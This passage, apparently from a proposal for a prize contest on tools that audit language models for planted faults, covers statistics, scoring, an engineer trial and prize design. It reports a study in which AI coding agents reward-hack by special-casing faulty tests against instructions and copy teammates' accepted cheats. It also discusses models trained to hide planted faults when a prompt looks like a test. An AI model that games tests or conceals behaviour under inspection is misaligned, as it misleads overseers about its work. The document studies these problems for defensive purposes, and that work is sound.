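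Stanford also scores each practice submission on a fresh sample of the hidden data, which makes it harder to tune a program to one fixed set.

The size of the sealed round depends on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. Suppose one method is right about 70 percent of models and another about 60 percent. The organisers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference between two equally good methods. If each method examines separate models, the number each needs is:

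n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The middle term measures how much luck affects the two scores.

Comparing two methods on the same models requires fewer models, because only those on which the methods disagree affect the comparison. About 230 models are enough if the methods disagree on 30 percent of them, and about 155 if they disagree on 20 percent. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* suggests a paired comparison of this kind, McNemar's test, for its final report. Its 240 cases would be enough at 30 percent disagreement if they were independent, but they come from only 30 problems.

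The 600 sealed models would not be independent either. Suppose they come in groups of ten that share a model family and type of training, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.05. The standard correction divides 600 by 1 + 9 × 0.05, leaving the equivalent of about 414 independent models. That is still enough to distinguish a method that scores 70 percent from one that scores 60 percent, even if the two methods' mistakes are unrelated.

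Organisers could build this many models only by planting each fault in a small set of added weights instead of retraining the whole model. Sheshadri and colleagues did this using 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents for each behaviour. TrojAI's language-model round had only 12 test models. Organisers would also need to confirm that the added weights are in place when a white-box tool runs. It is still in doubt whether they are for part of the lie-detection contest.

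Karvonen and colleagues warn that success on planted faults may not transfer to natural ones. The sealed round should therefore also include a few dozen natural faults that the organisers have found and measured, and the organisers should score these separately.

### Scoring a detector's probabilities

Each detector would report the probability that a model is faulty. The organisers would rank detectors by Brier score, as the Stanford contest does. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the model is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A detector that reports 90 percent scores 0.01 if the model is faulty and 0.81 if it is sound.

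A team does best under this rule by reporting the probability it believes. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being faulty, an answer of p has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest when p is 0.7. Log loss, which TrojAI and Facebook used, also favors honest answers, but its penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty for one model is never more than 1, so a few confident mistakes affect the ranking less.

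Beating 0.25 is harder than it sounds. The Center for Open Science ran a contest to predict which research findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. None of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25 on 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. In the second round, the best model from each of the 15 teams beat it.

Stanford's contest also measures how quickly a program learns. The organisers score it after giving it 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 results for a particular AI system and benchmark, then average the six scores, with the middle four counting double. A sealed round could similarly score entries as they receive more labelled models from an unfamiliar family, because a company that inspects a new kind of model may have only a handful of confirmed examples, or none.

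### What an alarm is worth

Half the models in the sealed round are faulty, but only 1 percent of a company's models might be seriously faulty. Suppose the company checks 10,000 models with a detector that catches 95 percent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. The detector catches 95 of the 100 faulty models and flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 16 percent of the 590 models it flags are faulty.

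The Brier score would not reveal this problem on a realistic mix of models. A program that always answered "1 percent" would score 0.0099, which looks excellent, without identifying any faulty models. Organisers should therefore publish each detector's false-alarm rate and the share of its alarms that would be right if 1 percent of models were faulty.

A detector can save a lot of money even if only 16 percent of its alarms are correct. Suppose an engineer needs four hours to investigate a model, at $150 an hour, and finds the fault in 60 percent of faulty models. Investigating all 1,000 models would cost $600,000 and find about six of the ten faults, at $100,000 per fault found. Investigating only the 59 models the detector flags would cost $35,400 and find about 5.7 faults, at about $6,200 each. This assumes the detector and the engineer do not tend to miss the same faults. If they do,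 the detector is worth less.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 percent for half the alarms to be right. Measuring a rate that low is one reason to include 300 sound models. If a detector flags none of them, and the models are independent, organisers can be 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent. A single false alarm raises that limit to 1.6 percent.

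### A trial with outside engineers

A good detector may still be useless to an engineer. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, one tool gave the auditing agent summaries of automated safety tests. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them. They also found one hidden behaviour, withholding information when a user might harm animals, in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents that used chat alone.

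The sealed round would therefore lead to a randomised trial. A standard AI agent would first try the eight best tools, and human engineers would then try the two that helped it most. This might miss a tool that suits people better than agents, but testing all eight on engineers would cost more than three times as much.

The trial would have 120 engineers with no connection to the teams. Each would inspect six models, two with each of the two tools and two with the best baseline. One model in each pair would be faulty and the other sound. The organisers would assign the models and the order at random, and no engineer would see the same model twice. Everyone would have the same general-purpose AI agent, since engineers would probably use one anyway. The teams would supply a manual and then stay out of the trial. Outsiders could not use most of the AI Cyber Challenge systems seven months after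 the final, and a trial like this would reveal such a problem before anyone won.

| Measure | How organisers would count it |
|---|---|
| Faults found | Share of faulty models for which the engineer names the fault and supplies an input that shows it |
| False alarms | Share of sound models that the engineer reports as faulty |
| Time | Hours until the engineer gives a final answer, up to four |
| Cost | Engineers' time and computing, divided by the number of faults found |

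Engineers would have one answer for each model, not the ten that AuditBench allowed.

Suppose engineers find 40 percent of the faults with the baseline and 60 percent with a new tool. Because the trial compares two tools with the baseline, the 5 percent limit is halved, and detecting this difference takes about 118 faulty models for each method. With 120 engineers, each method is tested on 120 faulty models. Detecting a ten-point difference, from 60 to 70 percent, would take about 430 engineers. The trial would therefore show only whether a tool helps a great deal, which is probably what a company wants to know before it changes how it works.

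The estimate of false alarms would be rougher. If the true rate is 5 percent, testing 120 sound models gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the much larger sealed round would measure small differences better. A pilot with ten engineers could also show whether four hours is long enough. The trial would take up to 2,880 hours of engineers' time and cost $432,000.

### Dividing the money

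The proposal has a prize fund of $2 million, the top of the range that the National Research Council recommended for first contests.

| Reward | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the sealed round | $400,000 | The eight best teams, $50,000 each |
| Score in the engineering trial | $400,000 | Any finalist that beats the baseline |
| Explanation | $400,000 | Teams whose account of their method survives testing |
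| Later use | $800,000 | Teams whose tools outside engineers keep using |

The competition would award 40 percent of its money for scores, half the share that ARC gave them. Another 20 percent would reward explanations, and the remaining 40 percent would reward later use of the entries. A sponsor that paid nothing for scores would learn little about which ideas work.

Paying eight teams after the sealed round would help those that cannot wait a year for their money, as DARPA's semifinal awards did. If neither finalist beat the baseline in the trial, the organisers would keep that $400,000. The farm-show judges set a good precedent in 1877, when they rejected every sheaf-binder.

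The judges who assess explanations would consider every entry that beat the baseline, not only the leaders. They would rerun the code, as the Stanford organisers plan to do, and check whether the score falls when they remove each part the team calls important. They could also reward a single useful component, such as Team DAD's laser sensor in the 2005 race.

Part of the prize money would reward later use of the tool. The sponsor would pay a quarter of this part once there was evidence that an engineer outside the team had used the tool on a real model and that the model's developer had fixed a fault as a result. It would pay the rest after a year of continued use. DARPA left about 40 percent of a similar fund unspent, so the sponsor should commit in advance to spending any unclaimed money on another round.

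Winning entries are far from certain to be used after a contest. DrivenData's *Life beyond the leaderboard*, which draws on more than a decade of running competitions, reports that many lead directly to systems in use, but that sometimes "nothing else happens". DrivenData sells competitions, so its examples are probably among the more successful ones.

If 20 equally good teams entered, the $1.2 million for scores and explanations would justify about $60,000 of effort from each. In many places, that would not pay one researcher for a year, so the sponsor should also provide computing. The AIMO contest lets teams apply for up to 10,000 hours on H200 processors, which would be worth $30,000 at $3 an hour. That is far more than the $500 award the organisers hoped to offer for the best method in each track.

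### Rules for AI agents

Most teams would probably use AI agents to write and test their entries, often several at a time with a shared record of past attempts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one agent in such a group cheats. It covered 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to write code that treated test cases specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams with a shared record, 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

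The promise of acceptance caused some cheating even when agents had no example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record who weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection, since a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

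The effect varied between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every problem also had a test that no honest program could pass, which should be rare in a well-run contest. But ARC's compute meter had several faults that entrants could exploit, so an organiser should expect some. These rules would limit the damage:

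- **Provisional scores.** The leaderboard would call an entry "provisional" until it had passed hidden tests. Vaid recommends accepting work only after such tests.
- **Removing cheats from view.** Organisers would delete the code of a disqualified entry from shared pages. Vaid has not tested whether this works, but leaving the code up with a "rejected" label clearly does not stop copying.
- **Early warnings.** Organisers would announce a scoring fault in a direct message to every team as soon as they confirmed it. A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 when the cheat had no label. Once the cheat was marked "accepted", 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning. An honest agent's note in the shared record made almost no difference.
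- **Payment for reports.** A team that reported a scoring fault would receive a bounty and could withdraw any entry that had used it. Entrants to ARC's contest could not withdraw theirs.
- **Fresh conversations.** Teams would start a new agent for each task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent.
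- **Responsibility.** Teams would disclose how they used agents and answer for what the agents did. As in ARC's contest, they would label any explanation from a model that nobody had checked.

The organisers would also accept only one scored submission a week from each team. ARC's first paid round allowed 50 a day, which makes it easier to tune an entry to the test.

### Cost, and the case for grants

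The whole competition would cost about $4.5 million. That includes $2 million in prizes, $432,000 for the trial, and $900,000 to make and check 900 models at $1,000 each. Giving each of 20 final entries four processor-hours per sealed model would add $144,000 at $3 an hour. The remaining $1 million would pay for staff and security. Only a pilot could show whether these guesses are close.

The same money would pay for four to 15 of Schmidt Sciences' interpretability grants. Grants remain the better choice for basic research, and for people who cannot afford to work for a 1 in 20 chance of a prize. A contest becomes more useful once several groups have tools they say work and a company has no reliable way to choose between them. This seems true of tools for auditing models in 2026.

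The sponsor could also stop early if no tool beat the best baseline in the sealed round. Cancelling the trial and the payments for later use would save about $1.6 million. The competition would still have produced 900 labelled models for other researchers to use and evidence that current tools are not good enough. A sponsor funding grants might take years to learn that.

### Access to frontier models, and help to capabilities

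The best AI models belong to companies that do not release their weights, so the contest would have to use open models, which are some months behind. A tool that works on open models may fail on a larger model.

The sealed format partly solves this problem. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST ran TrojAI's detectors inside isolated virtual machines because it did not fully trust the entrants' code. A company could run the winning tools on its own models in the same way, without giving anyone the weights. For a tool to qualify for a later-use payment, the company would have to tell the organisers how many alarms it had investigated and how many faults it had confirmed.

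Companies may refuse, particularly if the results could embarrass them. The sponsor should ask for written commitments before announcing the contest. If it gets none, it should offer the later-use money only for open models and say so.

Another objection is that better tools for finding faults would help companies build more capable coding models. They probably would, since a model that cheats on its tests is a worse product. It is hard to see how a tool could help engineers correct a model without also making it more useful. Organisers could at least avoid rewarding capability directly by giving no credit for higher coding scores.

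The faulty models could do harm if someone misused them. In the public models, organisers could plant a harmless marker where a real attacker would put a security hole. The sealed models could have more realistic faults, because they would stay on the organisers' computers.

### Models that recognise a test

A planted fault appears whenever the right situation arises. But a capable model with its own aims might behave well under inspection, and AIcrowd gives this concern as a reason for ARC's contest.

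Organisers could train some of the sealed models to hide their fault whenever a prompt looks like a test. For example, a model might insert a weakness into a company's software but write secure code when the file names suggest a benchmark. Comparing a tool's detection rates on these models and on ordinary faulty ones would show how far the tool relies on a model failing to recognise a test.

The evidence so far is discouraging for white-box tools, even though they ought to have an advantage here because the weights still contain the fault when the model behaves well. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues gave the stronger training against confessing, the agent did worse with white-box tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

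Even a tool that found all of these faults would have been tested only against concealment that people had thought to plant. A model might develop a different way of hiding, and the organisers could not write an answer key for that.
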